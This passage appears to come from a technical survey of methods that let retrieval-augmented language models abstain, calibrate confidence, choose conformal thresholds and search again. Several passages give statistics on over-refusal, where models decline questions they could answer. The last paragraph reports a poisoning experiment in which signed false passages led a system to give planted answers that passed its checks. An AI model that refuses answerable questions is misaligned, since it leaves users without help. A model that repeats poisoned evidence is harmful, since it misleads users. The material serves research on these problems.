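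Models that were better at refusing were not necessarily better calibrated. R-Tuning increased the share of good responses to distractors but worsened the Brier score, and the best-calibrated model never refused. Every kind of training also reduced the share of good responses when a good passage was present, probably because the models learned to rely less on the passages. Developers therefore have to measure refusals, confidence and ordinary accuracy separately.

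Zhou and colleagues reduced over-refusal further by measuring the model's uncertainty both with and without the documents. Their system abstains only if the model seems uncertain in both cases. Compared with a single threshold, this cut unnecessary refusals by the distractor-trained model from 46.2 to 17.6 percent and raised good responses from 67.3 to 72.9 percent. The test used only distractors, and the method requires running the model more often.

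#### Rewards for abstaining

TruthRL, a method by Wei and colleagues, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p averages 2p − 1 points by answering, so it should answer only if p is above 0.5. TruthRL therefore trains models with Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule at a threshold of 50 percent. Changing the reward for abstaining to r moves the threshold to (1 + r)/2. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents, in percent.

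| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −0.5 | 25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

With the neutral reward, the share of questions the model answered fell from 92.3 to 76 percent, and the share of those answers that were right rose from 53 to 74 percent. The total number of right answers also rose, so the gain in accuracy did not come only from answering fewer questions. When Wei and colleagues penalised abstentions as heavily as wrong answers, the model got 60.3 percent right but almost never abstained.

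Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, refined these rewards. TruthRL penalises every wrong answer equally, but CalibraRL takes more points from a confident one. Its confidence c is the average probability of the tokens in the answer:

- Right answer: 1 − 0.5(1 − c)²
- Wrong answer: −1 − 0.5c²

The reward for abstaining depends on how many of the model's other attempts at the same question were right. If only one of five was right, the method calculates an 89 percent probability that the model's true accuracy on that question is below half, assuming all accuracy levels were equally likely beforehand. An abstention then earns 0.39 points. If four were right, an abstention loses 0.39 points.

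The next table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over three question sets and calculated from the paper's scores. Every method received the same five Wikipedia passages for each question.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 2.5 7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.9 / 30.7 / 36.5 | 39.4 / 35.3 / 25.4 |
| R-Tuning | 30.5 / 16.1 / 53.4 | 36.1 / 22.7 / 41.2 |
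| TruthRL | 42.2 / 20.3 / 37.5 | 38.3 / 22.9 / 38.8 |
| CalibraRL | 36.0 / 14.2 / 49.8 | 40.0 / 19.2 / 40.8 |

With Qwen, CalibraRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than TruthRL. With Llama, it was just more cautious, giving about six fewer right answers and six fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Which method is better for Llama depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

This is hard to see from the headline scores because the papers define "truthfulness" differently. *TruthRL* subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that always abstains scores zero. The same model would score 100 percent in *CalibraRL*, which counts abstentions along with right answers.

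CalibraRL also reduced average ECE by 30.8 percent compared with the untrained models, from 0.349 to 0.242. Zhang and colleagues do not report ECE for TruthRL, so it is unclear which of the two calibrates better. ECE covers only answered questions, and Llama answered about 64 percent of questions before training and 50 percent after, so some of the improvement may come from declining harder questions.

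### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use one to select passages that support a claim:

1. Collect 99 claims for which people have marked the passages that truly support them.
2. Have a model score every passage from 0 to 1 for how well it supports its claim, and record the best score among each claim's true supporters.
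3. Sort the 99 scores from highest to lowest. For a 90 percent guarantee, take the 90th as the threshold.
4. For a new claim, show every passage that scores at least this much.

If the new claim comes from the same source as the other 99, its best score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of reaching the threshold. With n claims and a permitted failure rate of α, the threshold is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the scoring model is poor, though a poor model will usually need a lower threshold and show more passages.

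Jenkins and Cardei repeat the procedure for passages that contradict the claim. For example, one claim was that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. Their system returned one version of a Wikipedia paragraph, which gave 40,625 cases, as support and another version, which gave 40,627, as contradiction.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new claim must resemble a random draw from the same pool as the calibration claims. When this held, the share of claims whose search results included a true supporting passage stayed within 3.0 percentage points of the target. On a different collection of claims, the shortfall reached 12.7 points. Recalibrating separately for each group of claims closed much of the gap for supporting passages, but this requires new labelled examples.

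Search products often break this assumption because their indexes change, websites change their layout, and users ask about new events. A ferry company that calibrated its chatbot on winter questions would have no guarantee once the summer timetable began and tourists started using the chatbot.

The guarantee is also only an average over all claims, so the system can do worse on a particular subject. It applies only if the search has found a supporting passage, and it does not cover the system's final verdict on the claim. Other conformal methods limit the error rate among the answers a system gives, which is closer to what a user wants, but they too rely on exchangeability.

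### Judging the evidence and searching again

When the evidence falls short, a system can search for more instead of abstaining. Self-RAG, which Akari Asai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model to write special markers that indicate whether to search, whether a passage is relevant, and whether the passage supports what the model has written. Corrective retrieval, from 2024, adds a small model that grades the retrieved passages. If the grades are high, the system keeps the useful parts of the passages. If they are low, it discards the passages and searches the web. If the grades are inconclusive, it combines the useful parts with web results.

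A relevance grader can approve a page that lacks the answer. Joren and colleagues suggest using their sufficiency rater to decide when to search again, but they did not test this. Other methods search when the model is unsure. Zhou and colleagues point out that these methods use a fixed, hand-picked threshold, which assumes that the model's confidence means the same thing with every set of passages.

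Searching again can also make a model less willing to abstain, as it did in the *DeclineCraft* test. The extra searches use more tokens too. Xie and colleagues measured token use per correct response, counting a token read as a quarter of a token written and each search as 500 tokens. GPT-4o-mini without search used 176 tokens, while OpenAI's o4-mini deep research agent used about 38,900. Most models used the most tokens when they failed to abstain, because they kept searching for answers that did not exist.

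Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost per correct response but did not increase abstention on unanswerable questions, which fell from 46.6 to 45.4 percent. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones in the same conversation.

When six models first judged whether a question could be answered, their average abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2 to 61.5 percent, while their accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.4 to 69.9 percent. Showing the models examples of good abstentions raised abstention to 63.4 percent, with accuracy at 69.6 percent. Both changes also reduced the average cost per correct response. A system that searches again should have a limit on the number of searches and an instruction to abstain when it reaches that limit.

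### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective generation | Past answers marked right or wrong | Some right answers withheld, extra calls to a model | The threshold may not suit new kinds of question |
| Confidence rewards | Access to the model's parameters, questions with known answers | A training run, and lost accuracy if the reward is badly designed | When to abstain |
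| NOVA | Access to the parameters, about 2,000 filtered examples | A training run, longer answers | Parametric knowledge may be out of date |
| Refusal training and TruthRL | Access to the parameters, questions with known answers | A training run, some right answers lost | Over-refusal, and confidence in the answers it still gives |
| Conformal methods | Labelled examples like the future questions | More passages to read, regular recalibration | Changing sources, and evidence the search missed |
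| Searching again | A way to judge the evidence, more searches | Time and money | Questions that no document answers |

A company that rents a commercial model usually cannot retrain it with custom rewards, so it cannot use many of the methods in the table. It can still withhold answers, change the prompt, calibrate thresholds and limit searches. It can also combine methods, for instance by searching once more when the context is insufficient, then withholding the answer if the score is still low. The training methods have better reported results, but these come from open models with three to eight billion parameters, and it is unknown how much the largest current models would gain.

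All of these methods are weak against a false document that looks like good evidence. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added false passages to a document collection and gave the collection a valid digital signature. They then asked their system 30 questions it had previously answered correctly. It answered none correctly and gave the planted answer to 14. Of those 14 answers, 13 passed the similarity gate, a check that the wording appeared in the passages, and an entailment model's check for support.
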